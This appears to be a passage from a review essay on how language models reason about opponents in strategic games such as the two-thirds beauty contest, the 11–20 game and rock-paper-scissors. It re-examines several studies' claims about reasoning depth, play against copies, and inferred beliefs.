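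The claim of a consistent ranking is weaker, because Kim selected the 21 models for showing it. Each model had to guess significantly lower against AIs than against humans, and its median against AIs "like you" could not be higher than its median against other AIs. The selection therefore guaranteed Kim's result that all 21 guessed lower against AIs. It also removed two Gemini models whose medians rose when the prompt added "like you". Across all 28 models, adding those words lowered the median by 0.45 on average, which is not significantly different from zero. Without Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the average drop is 0.9 and is significant.

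The typical model among the 21 showed no drop in its median guess. Twelve already had a median of 0 against other AIs and could not go lower, as Kim acknowledges. Their average guesses fell because they gave fewer answers above 0. GPT-4.1's average, for example, went from 5.10 to 0.86 while its median stayed at 0. A model might become more consistent in this way without believing that it is more rational than other AIs.

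The paper also reports gaps between the average guesses that don't match the averages themselves. Across the 21 models, the averages were 19.01 against humans, 5.39 against other AIs and 3.72 against AIs "like you".

| Gap | Reported mean gap | Difference between the reported averages | Recalculated from each model's medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans to other AIs | 15.6 | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| Other AIs to AIs "like you" | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
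| Humans to AIs "like you" | 16.3 | 15.3 | 16.8 |

Most of the mismatch arises because Kim calculated the gaps from each model's median and the averages from individual guesses. The rest comes from an error in the last row, where the total gap has to equal the sum of the other two but doesn't. The reported median gap of 20 between humans and other AIs is the difference between two group medians. The median of the models' individual gaps is 16. None of this changes the direction of the results.

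### Whether a lower guess requires self-awareness

A model can guess lower against AIs because it believes that AIs reason well, even if it has no view of itself. Similarly, the students in New York guessed lower against graduate students than against one another, and this difference did not measure their self-awareness.

The words "like you" do refer to the model, but they might lower its guess for at least two other reasons. They may rule out weak or outdated AIs that "other AI models" could include. They may also suggest that all the players will reason the same way and choose the same number, which would have to be 0 because only 0 is two-thirds of itself. A model could reach 0 this way while believing that all the players, including itself, are ordinary.

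A more direct test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* asked models to anticipate their own answers before giving them. The models had limited success, and all but one may have used another strategy to make up for an inability to model themselves. Kim's results don't require that ability, because a model can expect AIs to play the equilibrium without being able to predict its own play.

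### Opponents described as LLMs or as "yourself"

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli made a similar comparison with their eight models, in a two-thirds contest with 11 players and guesses from 0 to 100. They described the opponents as humans, LLMs, experts or "yourself", and in one condition gave no description. The table gives the most common level for each model, with "equilibrium" for answers of 0.

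| Model | Not described | Humans | LLMs | Experts | "Yourself" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3 | 2 | 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| o3-mini | Equilibrium | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Equilibrium |
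| DeepSeek V3 | Equilibrium | 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Equilibrium | 2 | Equilibrium | 5 | Equilibrium |

All eight models played more deeply against LLMs than against humans. Three of them played the equilibrium when the prompt didn't describe the opponents but played at level 2 or 4 when it called them "humans", so their shallow play was clearly a response to the opponent.

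The depths in this comparison come partly from the models' written reasoning. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also report the average step at which the final answer first appeared in that reasoning, and they score a jump to the equilibrium as 10. An average of 10 therefore means that the model always jumped to the equilibrium rather than working through ten best responses.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of their beliefs about opponents. Some models reasoned that LLMs learn from human data and so probably play one level above people. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled predicted that most other LLMs would be at level 3 or 4 and played one level deeper. This prediction assumes shallower reasoning by other AIs than the belief that they all play 0.

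Every model chose the equilibrium against "yourself", while only five did so against LLMs. The two versions of Claude and DeepSeek R1 account for the difference. They may have rated themselves above other LLMs, as Kim interprets it, or they may have reasoned that identical players must all choose the same number. The levels alone don't distinguish between these explanations, and they are even harder to interpret when the opponent is a real copy.

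### What an exact copy does to the two games

If all the players in a beauty contest are exact copies of the same model and always give the same answer, they share the prize whatever number they guess. If they all guess 50, for example, the target is 33.3 and every guess misses it by the same distance. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) make this point in a footnote in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. A model that knows it faces exact copies has no reason to prefer 0 to any other number, so a guess of 50 is not evidence that it cannot reason.

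The model gets a different answer if it treats the copies' guess as fixed. If the others guess 50, the model can win the whole prize by guessing slightly lower. But the copies have the same reason to guess lower, and this reasoning stops only at 0. A guess of 0 therefore fits both ways of thinking, since it is also one of the many guesses that tie.

In the 11–20 game, exact copies always make the same request, so neither can earn the bonus for requesting one less than the other. Each receives only the amount it requested.

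| Shared request | Usual level | Each copy receives | Payoff from asking for one less if the copy did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 39 |
| 19 | 1 | 19 | 38 |
| 18 | 2 | 18 | 37 |
| 17 | 3 | 17 | 36 |

Two exact copies that make the same request do best by requesting 20. The usual coding, which Manning and Horton also follow in *General Social Agents* (2025), places 20 at level 0, so a model that correctly chooses 20 against an exact copy is coded the same as one that has not considered its opponent. If the model instead treats the copy's request as fixed at 20, it requests 19, for an expected payoff of 39. The copy does the same, and both receive 19. Further rounds of undercutting raise the observed level and lower what each copy receives.

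Decision theorists disagree about which calculation is rational, and they usually discuss it with a prisoner's dilemma. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the opponent is a perfect psychological twin. Someone who follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, defects because their choice cannot affect the twin's. Someone who follows functional decision theory cooperates because they regard both choices as results of the same reasoning.

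*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes that many decision theorists defend defection even against a perfect copy. It argues that anyone writing a program to play against an exact copy of itself would do better to write one that cooperates. Experimenters don't need to settle this dispute, but they do need to know that the usual levels of reasoning depth assume the case for defection, because they treat the opponent's move as fixed.

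### Copies that do not always agree

Two calls to a language model rarely behave as exact copies, because the model samples its words at random, but some could come close. In Kim's study, o1 answered 0 in all 50 trials when its opponents were AIs "like you". Most of the other models varied at least a little.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two samples of the same model give the same answer. The study put 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, to 16 models and 301 people. Some prompts only asked for an answer, while others promised a reward for matching another player's answer or for differing from it.

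| Task | Two people | Two samples of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just give an answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 9% |

These figures show that samples of one model are more alike than people are, though not identical, and that how much they agree depends on what they are trying to do. The figures don't measure how often two samples would agree in a strategic game with numbers.

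In the 11–20 game, even a small amount of disagreement matters. Suppose a model is deciding between 20 and 19, and expects its copy to make the same choice with probability q and the other choice otherwise. Asking for 20 is worth 20. Asking for 19 is worth

19 + 20(1 − q)

which is more than 20 whenever q is below 95%. If the copy agrees 90% of the time, asking for 19 is worth 21. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* suggests that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is still prudent against an opponent who makes the same choice 90% of the time. In the 11–20 game, that much agreement is not enough to make 20 the better request.

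The model could also think of itself as choosing a set of probabilities that both samples will use. If each sample independently asks for 19 with probability a and for 20 otherwise, the average payoff to each is

20 − a + 20a(1 − a)

This is highest when a is 47.5%, where each sample receives about 24.5. That is more than the 20 they would get by always asking for 20, or the 20 they would average in the Nash equilibrium. Lower requests do not help because 20 and 19 already give the best chance of a bonus while giving up the least money. The best shared plan for two samples therefore uses only requests that are scored as levels 0 and 1 under the standard coding.

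Random sampling does not help in the same way in the beauty contest. The players compete for a fixed prize, so if they all use the same probabilities, each wins the same share on average. Copies of one model that all play the equilibrium therefore win no more on average than copies that all pick at random.

A prompt that mentions "a copy" can therefore mean several things, and the best play differs.

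| Opponent | What it shares with the model | Best play in the 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same answer every time | 20, if the model treats the two choices as one |
| Another sample of the same model | The same probabilities but separate draws | 20 slightly more than half the time and 19 otherwise, if the model can choose the probabilities for both |
| A model "like you" | Some unspecified similarity | The best reply to whatever the model expects |

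Two samples may also receive different prompts. If one is told it is player 1 and the other that it is player 2, they can choose differently even if they are otherwise identical. An experimenter who wants to test reasoning about exact copies should tell the model that the copy sees the same prompt and always gives the same answer. If the model asks for 17 against a person and 20 against the exact copy, the 20 is not a sign of shallow reasoning.

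### Do models reason differently about copies?

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was the same model, and had them play one round each of several games without communicating. They scored each result from −1 for the worst joint payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 0.5 and most of the smaller open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in that game and scores 0, so these models often cooperated.

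Sinishaw and colleagues link this to superrationality, the idea that a player can predict an identical opponent's move by looking at its own reasoning. The result fits that idea, but some models may cooperate with any opponent. The study compares the models' play with the equilibrium, not with their play against other opponents, so it can't show that the mention of a copy made them cooperate.

Games that reward the two copies for choosing different actions were harder for many of the open-weight models. Several scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, because both copies favoured the same action. The copies could have avoided this without communicating, because each submitted probabilities and could have split them evenly. The two hosted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did much better in these games.

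Ballestero and colleagues did vary what they told the model about the other player. In their main experiment, the prompt described it as "another LLM". When they changed this to an identical copy, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching task and fell by 2.0 points in the task that rewarded differing. Neither change was significant on average, although models without special training in reasoning got significantly better at differing. The models' written reasoning changed more than their choices. When they had to differ from a copy, they more often mentioned randomising, which is the right approach.

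Naming a model as its own opponent can also change how it plays, though not in a consistent direction. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models contribute 0 to 10 points to a shared pot in each of 20 rounds. The prompt said that the opponent was either "another AI agent" or the model itself, although GPT-4o was actually playing Claude Sonnet 4. When both models were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o gave 2.3 points less per round if told it was playing itself. When both were told to maximise their own payoff, it gave 3.0 points more. These differences shrank to −0.5 and 0.1 after Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules each round.

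These games suggest that telling a model its opponent is a copy can affect its willingness to cooperate as well as its belief about how well the opponent reasons, though none of them measures depth of reasoning. In the 11–20 game, a model could request 20 against a copy because it is willing to cooperate or because of what it believes about the copy's reasoning.

### What the human opponents know

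People may also change their play when they know they face a language model. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 university students play a two-thirds contest for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

The order of the tasks may explain some of the drop, since students always played the language models after several contests against people. One of the four sessions began with the three-player contest against people, before the students had any practice. Without that session, the difference in average guesses falls from 6 points to 4 and is no longer significant. The share choosing 0 still rises, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but that change is also not quite significant.

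Eleven students chose 0 against the models. Six said the models would be able to reason their way to 0, while four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, guessed 50. They were already old when the students played in April 2024. The students who chose 0 still won, because any guess below 50 beat two guesses of 50.

These results complicate the comparison between human and AI opponents, because a model's best guess against people depends on whom those people think they are playing. In a large group, the target is about 19 if people average 29 when they expect human opponents, and about 15 if they average 23 because they expect language models. Kim's prompt describes the opponents as human but doesn't specify what they know about whom they are playing. The typical guess of 20 is about right against people who think they are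 playing one another, and somewhat high against people who know that they face an AI.

An experimenter could test whether a model takes this into account by running the human condition twice, telling the model in one version that the people had already chosen their numbers while playing one another, as in the replacement method, and in the other that they had chosen while expecting to face language models. A model that accounts for its opponents' beliefs should guess lower in the second version.

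## Inferring an opponent's depth from its moves and acting on it

A player who isn't told how deeply its opponent reasons has to infer it from the opponent's past moves. Doing this well can take three abilities: predicting the next move, identifying the depth of reasoning behind the moves, and choosing the best response. A player can have some of these without the others. For example, a player who notices that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always repeats its last move can beat it without knowing how it reasons. A player who knows that an opponent is at level 2 can still lose by reasoning at level 4 instead of level 3.

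### Predicting moves without identifying depth

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, and compared the results with records of 411 people who had played the same programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the player's last move. Others tracked the player's habits and countered the move they predicted.

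Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the programs that followed fixed rules, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. Late in the games, people won about as often as these models. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on. People and models generally did worse against the programs that adapted.

Wang and colleagues then searched for short programs that could predict each player's choices, using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code to improve its score. The program that describes people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models keep a separate count for each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 divides the counts more finely still. None of the programs allows for an opponent that is predicting the player, so all the players are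 classed as level 1. On this account, the stronger models won by tracking their opponents' moves in more detail rather than by reasoning more deeply.

That account may understate the models' depth. A player has no reason to go beyond level 1 against an opponent that follows a fixed rule, and Wang and colleagues chose the simplest program that fitted each player nearly as well as the best-fitting one. They present the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose.

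Older models could fail even to predict an opponent's moves. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), six models from the time of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 played against two programs that followed equally simple rules. The first program repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its last one. On average, the models won 4.5 more rounds than this program. The second program repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one beats. The models won 6.4 fewer rounds than this program, while people won 6.4 more.

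### Recovering depth from choices

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether players adjust to an opponent's depth by using three algorithms that played rock-paper-scissors at levels 0, 1 and 2. People played 40 rounds against each algorithm, while each run of a language model faced only one. For the models, the letters J, Q and Z replaced the names rock, paper and scissors, because models tend to favour some of those names. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one.

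| Player | Change in average points per round for each extra level of opponent depth |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.057 |
| People | −0.032 |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict the opponent's move first | −0.116 |
| DeepSeek | −0.233 |

GPT-5 did better as its opponents reasoned more deeply, while every other player did worse. The conditions favoured the language models, which saw the last ten rounds on every turn and had no time limit. People had three seconds per choice and had to rely on memory.

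The scores alone don't show whether GPT-5 identified its opponent's depth, so Sohail and colleagues fitted a statistical model called CHASE to the choices of 184 people and of the language models. CHASE assumes that a level-0 player tends to repeat its most frequent moves.

| Opponent's level | What the opponent expects from the player | Opponent's move | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No expectation | Rock | Paper |
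| 1 | Rock again | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | Paper, the reply to a level-0 opponent | Scissors | Rock |

In the CHASE model, if the opponent now plays scissors, the player's belief shifts towards level 2. The player then replies to the move they expect, with some random error. Fitting the model means finding the parameter values that make the player's actual choices most likely. One parameter, κ, is the greatest depth the player can use. Others control how fast beliefs respond to evidence and how random the choices are. The fitted model gives estimates of the player's capacity and of the depth they believe the opponent is using in each round.

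No single round could provide both. In the table, the reply to a level-2 opponent is rock, but a level-0 player who repeats rock would also choose it. If the opponent had mostly chosen scissors instead, levels 1 and 2 would both play paper. Different rounds distinguish different levels, so the method needs many rounds.

By this measure, GPT-5 most often played one level above its opponent at all three depths. People and DeepSeek clearly did so only against level 0. Beating a level-2 opponent takes a κ of 3. The estimated κ was 3 for 174 of 188 GPT-5 players (each combining three runs), 80 of 184 people and under 2% of DeepSeek players. Over half of the people therefore seem to have lacked the capacity to beat a level-2 opponent, at least with three seconds to think.

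These estimates depend heavily on the fitted model. In 45% of rounds, the player's estimated beliefs gave no opponent level more than 50% probability, and the main analysis of depth excludes those rounds. A different model of reasoning fitted GPT-5 better once Sohail and colleagues accounted for CHASE's extra complexity. Players whose estimated beliefs were more often correct did not score significantly higher.

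GPT-5 might also have beaten deeper opponents by tracking past moves. A level-1 opponent plays whatever beats the player's most common recent move. A player could spot that pattern in the ten-round record and exploit it without considering what the opponent believes. The programs that AlphaEvolve found for GPT 5.1 make this explanation plausible.

### Thirty past moves

Zhang and Sarkar ran a second experiment with the four games from their test of models that know the opponent's level. This time, the prompt gave only the rules, and the model could request 30 of the opponent's past moves. For opponents at level 1 and above, a program drew these moves at random with probabilities

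P(s) ∝ exp(λ × ũ(s))

Here ũ(s) is the payoff of move s against the level below, rescaled so that the worst move gets 0 and the best gets 1. A higher λ makes the opponent choose its best move more often. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-1 opponent's best move is 68, which it chooses about 10% of the time when λ is 1, 30% when λ is 3 and 96% when λ is 10.

Accuracy was poor at the two noisier settings. The table shows the results for λ = 10, where the moves gave the clearest evidence. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows how often a player maximising expected payoff would have matched the answer key.

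| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek v4 Pro | Payoff-maximising player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 81.0% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 80% |
| Ring 11–20 | 61.1% | 64.4% | 65.6% | 55.0% | 44% |
| All-pay auction | 14.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 18.0% | 10% |
| Demand game | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

Three of these models had scored above 80% in both the auction and the demand game when they knew the opponent's level. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that having to infer the level from past moves sharply reduces accuracy. But their answer key gives the best reply to an opponent who never makes a mistake, and these opponents often made mistakes.

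In the demand game, for example, a level-1 opponent's best claim is 19, but it claims 19 only 41% of the time, even at λ = 10. Otherwise it mostly claims 18, 17 or 16. The key's answer is to claim 18, which earns about 5.9 on average because it usually fails unless the opponent claims exactly 19. Claiming 15 earns about 10.5 but counts as three levels too deep under the key. In the auction, the key's bid of 2 against a level-1 opponent earns 7.4, while a bid of 3 earns 8.1.

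The models' low scores are therefore close to what good play would produce. In the auction, a payoff-maximising player would be within one level of the key 90% of the time, compared with 78% to 90% for the models. This doesn't prove that the models played well, but someone could check by using the released records of their moves to calculate what each move earns on average.

The same problem affects the finding about non-strategic opponents. Zhang and Sarkar report that the models identified a level-0 opponent accurately but then went several steps beyond the single best response they needed. The 30 moves of this opponent were completely random. Against random bids from 0 to 10 in the auction, a bid of b earns an average of

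(b + 6) / 11

Since this rises with b, the best bid is 10. The key's answer is 1, and a bid of 10 is scored as level 10, so a model that makes one correct best response appears to have taken ten steps. In the demand game, the best claim against random play is 10, which earns 9.0, while the key's answer of 19 earns 1.7.

It is also doubtful that the models had identified this opponent. The scoring counts a belief as accurate if it names the level-0 move from the earlier experiment, such as a bid of 0, but a record of random moves gives no evidence for that move. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of over-iteration, taking more reasoning steps than the opponent's depth calls for.

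Zhang and Sarkar also looked for passages where a model's written reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice, for example by saying what the opponent expects the model to do. The figures cover all three noise levels.

| Model | Accuracy with such a statement | Accuracy without one | Share of trials with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 21.4% | 10.4% | 65.7% |
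| Gemma 4 31B | 20.6% | 15.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 29.6% | 12.4% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 19.3% | 6.0% |

Every model was more accurate in the trials with such a statement. But the statements may not have caused the higher accuracy, because a clear pattern in the past moves could make a model more likely both to describe the opponent's thinking and to answer correctly. Sonnet made the fewest of these statements and had the highest overall accuracy, about 21% compared with 17% to 18% for the others, so Zhang and Sarkar's figures don't support their claim that the better models made them more often.

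### Giving the model the opponent's true belief

A test of whether a model can infer an opponent's beliefs is more convincing when the experimenter knows those beliefs. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used a hide-and-seek game in which both players repeatedly choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point when the choices match and loses one when they differ, and the hider gets the opposite. The opponents were learning programs, some of which modelled how the other player learns. At every round, the researchers could read from the program's state the exact probabilities that the program assigned to the model's choices and those of its own next move. They could therefore score a model's report of the opponent's belief separately from its forecast of the opponent's move.

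GPT-5.4 was given recorded games, along with other information that varied across conditions. When it had the opponent's exact rules for updating its beliefs, GPT-5.4's forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 decisions, so it could evidently carry out the calculation.

GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had only the record of play. Over 24 matches, its reports of the opponent's belief had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 50%.

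In a third test, GPT-5.4 chose its move after receiving either its own earlier report of the opponent's belief or the true belief.

| Belief supplied | Best action chosen | Error in forecasting the opponent's move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's own report | 36 of 54 | 0.043 |
| The true belief | 52 of 54 | 0.015 |

Beliefs taken from other matches led to worse choices than the true beliefs did, so the correctness of the information mattered. GPT-5.4 could follow the rules and usually chose well once it had the right belief, so its main difficulty was forming that belief. However, the test makes the rest of the task easy, because a model that knows the hider expects it to choose the first action needs only one more step to predict that the hider will choose the second. The 54 decisions also came from only six matches.

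### What counts as a model's belief

Xie and colleagues measure belief by asking the model for a number, Zhang and Sarkar take it from a sentence in the model's reasoning, and CHASE estimates the belief that would best explain the player's moves.

A stated number is easy to score, but asking a model for one can change how it plays. In another game, Sohail and colleagues had models play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. All three models they tested this way earned higher payoffs when they were first asked to predict the employer's choice. Yet only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, and Gemini's were worse than chance. DeepSeek had shirked in nearly 99% of rounds without the request, so the request may have helped it just by making its play less predictable.

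A model's written reasoning may not show how uncertain it is about its opponent. The deepest opponent in the modified 11–20 game usually asked for 52, and the models' stated beliefs about this were nearly always right. The correct request in the answer key is 50, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar treat this as a failure to act on a correct belief, yet this opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time. Asking for 50 earns 50 plus a bonus of 24 when the opponent asks for 52, which averages 68.3, less than a safe 70. It would beat 70 only if the chance of 52 were above five in six. A model that wrote "they will probably choose 52" could therefore have had good reason to ask for 70.

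The belief that would justify a move, often called a revealed belief, does not depend on the model's words. For a move a, it is the set of beliefs b to which a is a best response:

{b : a ∈ BR(b)}

A single move is often consistent with many different beliefs about the opponent. A seeker who picks the first action shows only that they think the hider is at least 50% likely to pick it too, so forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same move. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives an extreme case from repeated games in which players cooperate or defect. The model identified a random opponent only 26% of the time but chose the best action 87% of the time, because defecting is a safe choice when a player is unsure whom it faces.

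Inferring a player's beliefs from its moves also requires assuming that the player best responds to those beliefs. Revealed beliefs therefore cannot show whether a player acts on its beliefs, since any move that is a best response to some belief will appear to follow from the player's beliefs.

Researchers can also try to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compared these beliefs with the ones models stated. When the belief about the opponent's strategy stayed internal, the models tended to choose whichever action was labelled A. Writing the belief into the prompt largely removed this bias. So a model can have information about its opponent that does not fully determine its move.

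### When the measures disagree

A model can act consistently on its beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards for forecasting accurately and for acting on its forecasts. Its stated predictions, best replies and final moves then agreed with one another more than 99% of the time. But its forecasts were less accurate than always answering 50%, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078.

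Before training, the same model often named the wrong reply to the move it had predicted. Its reply was correct in 959 of 1,000 decisions as a hider but only 394 as a seeker, fewer than it would have got by guessing. As a seeker, it seems to have often used the hider's rule of choosing differently from the opponent when it should have matched. A more accurate belief about the opponent would not fix this mistake. In a similar check, GPT-5.4's choices fitted its stated forecasts in all 54 decisions.

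Agreement between a belief and a move still doesn't show that the belief produced the move. In games with hidden information, including a simplified form of poker, *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared models' actions with the best response to the belief the model stated and the best response to the belief that equilibrium play would justify. The actions fitted both about equally well, and they did not follow the stated beliefs more often when those beliefs were more accurate.

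A stronger test is to change the belief and see whether the move changes. When Xie and colleagues gave a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B either the opponent's true belief or one from another match, its choice differed in only 62 of 600 decisions. GPT-5.4 lost an average of about 0.3 points more per decision with a belief from another match than with the true one, so the content of the belief affected its choices. This shows only that GPT-5.4 uses a belief it is given, and it might not use one it forms itself in the same way.

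An experimenter could look into that by asking the model, in a separate session, how likely the opponent is to make each possible move. Asking for all the probabilities would avoid the problem with the model that expected 52 and asked for 70. If the model's move is not the best response to those probabilities, the experimenter can state them as facts in the prompt and ask it to choose again. If it then gives the best response, it can act on such a belief, so its first move was probably based on something other than the probabilities it reported. If it still chooses badly, the problem is in the step from belief to action.

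## When deeper play earns less

How much a player loses by taking too many steps depends on the game. In Zhang and Sarkar's modified 11–20 game, players receive the number they request, plus 24 if it is exactly two less than the opponent's request or 8 if it is exactly one less. Against a level-0 opponent, who asks for 70, a level-1 player asks for 68 and earns 92. A level-2 player asks for 66, misses both bonuses and earns 66. A level-10 player asks for 50 and earns 50. A player who ignores the opponent and asks for 70 earns 70, more than any player at level 2 or above.

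The same calculation for the other three games gives quite different losses. The table shows what each level earns against level-0 opponents.

| Player's level | Modified 11–20 | Ring 11–20 | All-pay auction | Demand game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 92 | 27 | 11 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 66 | 14 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 64 | 11 | 9 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 62 | 18 | 8 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 7.2 |

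Reasoning one step too far lowers a player's payoff by 26 in the modified 11–20 game, but by only 0.8 in the demand game and 1 in the auction, where the deeper player still wins but pays a little more. Stopping one step short lowers the payoff far more in the auction (by 5) and the demand game (by 15.2). In the ring game, a level-4 player earns more than a level-2 player because the best replies jump upwards at some levels.

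These differences affect what a player should do when unsure about the opponent. Suppose the opponent is at level 1 with probability q and otherwise at level 0. In the auction, the level-1 bid of 1 earns 11 − 6q on average, while the level-2 bid of 2 always earns 10, so level 2 is better when q is above 17%. The threshold is 5% in the demand game, 54% in the modified 11–20 game, and 65% in the ring game if both neighbours are at the same level. A player who thinks the opponent is probably at level 0 may therefore be right to play at level 2 in the auction, even though that looks one step too deep.

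### The original 11–20 game against people

Against people, a request of s in the original game earns

s + 20 × (share of people who request s + 1)

In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, 74% of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. Requests of 16, 17 and 18, which are levels 4, 3 and 2, undercut these by one. The payoffs of these three requests average 17 + 20 × 0.74 / 3 = 21.9, so at least one of them earned at least that much.

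Deeper requests could not have earned as much. The remaining 26% of students asked for 20 or for 16 and below, so a player at level 5 or deeper would have earned the bonus at most 26% of the time. That limits average earnings to 15 + 5.2 = 20.2 at level 5, 19.2 at level 6 and 16.2 at level 9. A player at level 6 or deeper would therefore have earned less on average than someone who asked for 20.

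### Why extra capacity alone does no harm

These figures might suggest that a player is better off being unable to reason so far. But a player who can take ten steps can also make the level-1 move. Let U(a) be the average payoff of move a against what the opponents actually do, and a(k) the level-k move. A player with a capacity of C steps can choose any move from a(0) to a(C), and a further step adds a move to the list without removing any:

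max{U(a(0)), …, U(a(C + 1))} ≥ max{U(a(0)), …, U(a(C))}

The more capable player can therefore always do at least as well if they know how the opponents will play and act on that knowledge. The argument also assumes that thinking is free and the opponents do not react to the player's ability.

A player that can reason further can earn less when its belief about its opponent is wrong. In the modified 11–20 game, two players might both think their opponent is at level 5 when it is really at level 1 and asks for 68. The player that can take only two steps of reasoning asks for 66 and earns 90, because it cannot reason far enough to act on its false belief. The player that can take six steps asks for 58 and earns 58. Training a model to reason further could lower its earnings in the same way if it already overrates its opponents.

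A player may also believe correctly that the opponent is at level 1 and still reason to level 6. This over-iteration leads to the same request of 58, so telling the two faults apart requires separate evidence of what the player believes. Zhang and Sarkar's experiment with random opponents is only weak evidence that models over-iterate.

Another fault is to give the equilibrium answer out of habit. In a beauty contest with many players, the textbook answer is 0, but 0 rarely wins. Alekseenko and colleagues summarise an experiment by Gill and coauthors in which high cognitive ability moved people's guesses towards 0. People with good judgment also guessed lower on average than people with poor judgment, but they were less inclined to choose 0 itself.

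Being able to reason further costs a player nothing unless the player takes the extra steps. If each step costs c, a player who works through ten steps against a level-0 opponent and then asks for 68 gets 92 − 10c, while a player who stops after one step gets 92 − c. But a player may not know that the extra steps are useless until after taking them. For a language model, writing a longer chain of reasoning would take more time and computing power, which a score based only on payoffs in the game leaves out.

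A reputation for deep reasoning can reduce the earnings of even a player who predicts opponents perfectly. In the modified 11–20 game, the best reply to a level-k opponent earns 92 − 2k. If a level-0 opponent, who would have asked for 70, moves up to level 3 after hearing that the player is a strong reasoner, the player's maximum earnings fall from 92 to 86.

People do seem to react this way. In *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, Di Cagno and Lin (2025) studied beauty contests in which an AI advised some participants. The advised participants' opponents overestimated what the AI could do, so they reasoned more deeply. In a beauty contest, though, deeper reasoning lowers the winning target and leaves the prize unchanged, so a model that anticipates the reaction doesn't have to lose anything.

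### Do models lose by overrating people?

HSE University announced that models often play "too smart" and lose because they overrate people. But Dolan, reporting on the same study, writes that the models often outperform humans. The study does not determine who would have won, which depends on how close each guess came to the winning target.

The next table shows that target for the four 18-player contests with a published human average, and how far each model's average guess was above or below the target. Including the model's own guess in the average would move the target by at most 1.3.

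| Opponents | Human average | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's undergraduates, p = 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | −0.8 | +6.9 | +6.1 | −4.4 | −11.5 |
| Nagel's undergraduates, p = 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | −8.3 | −2.5 | −2.2 | −9.6 | −21.7 |
| First-year economics students, p = 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | +1.0 | +6.6 | +4.2 | +3.8 | −3.6 |
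| Conference audience, p = 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | +2.7 | +7.9 | +8.9 | −5.3 | −11.9 |

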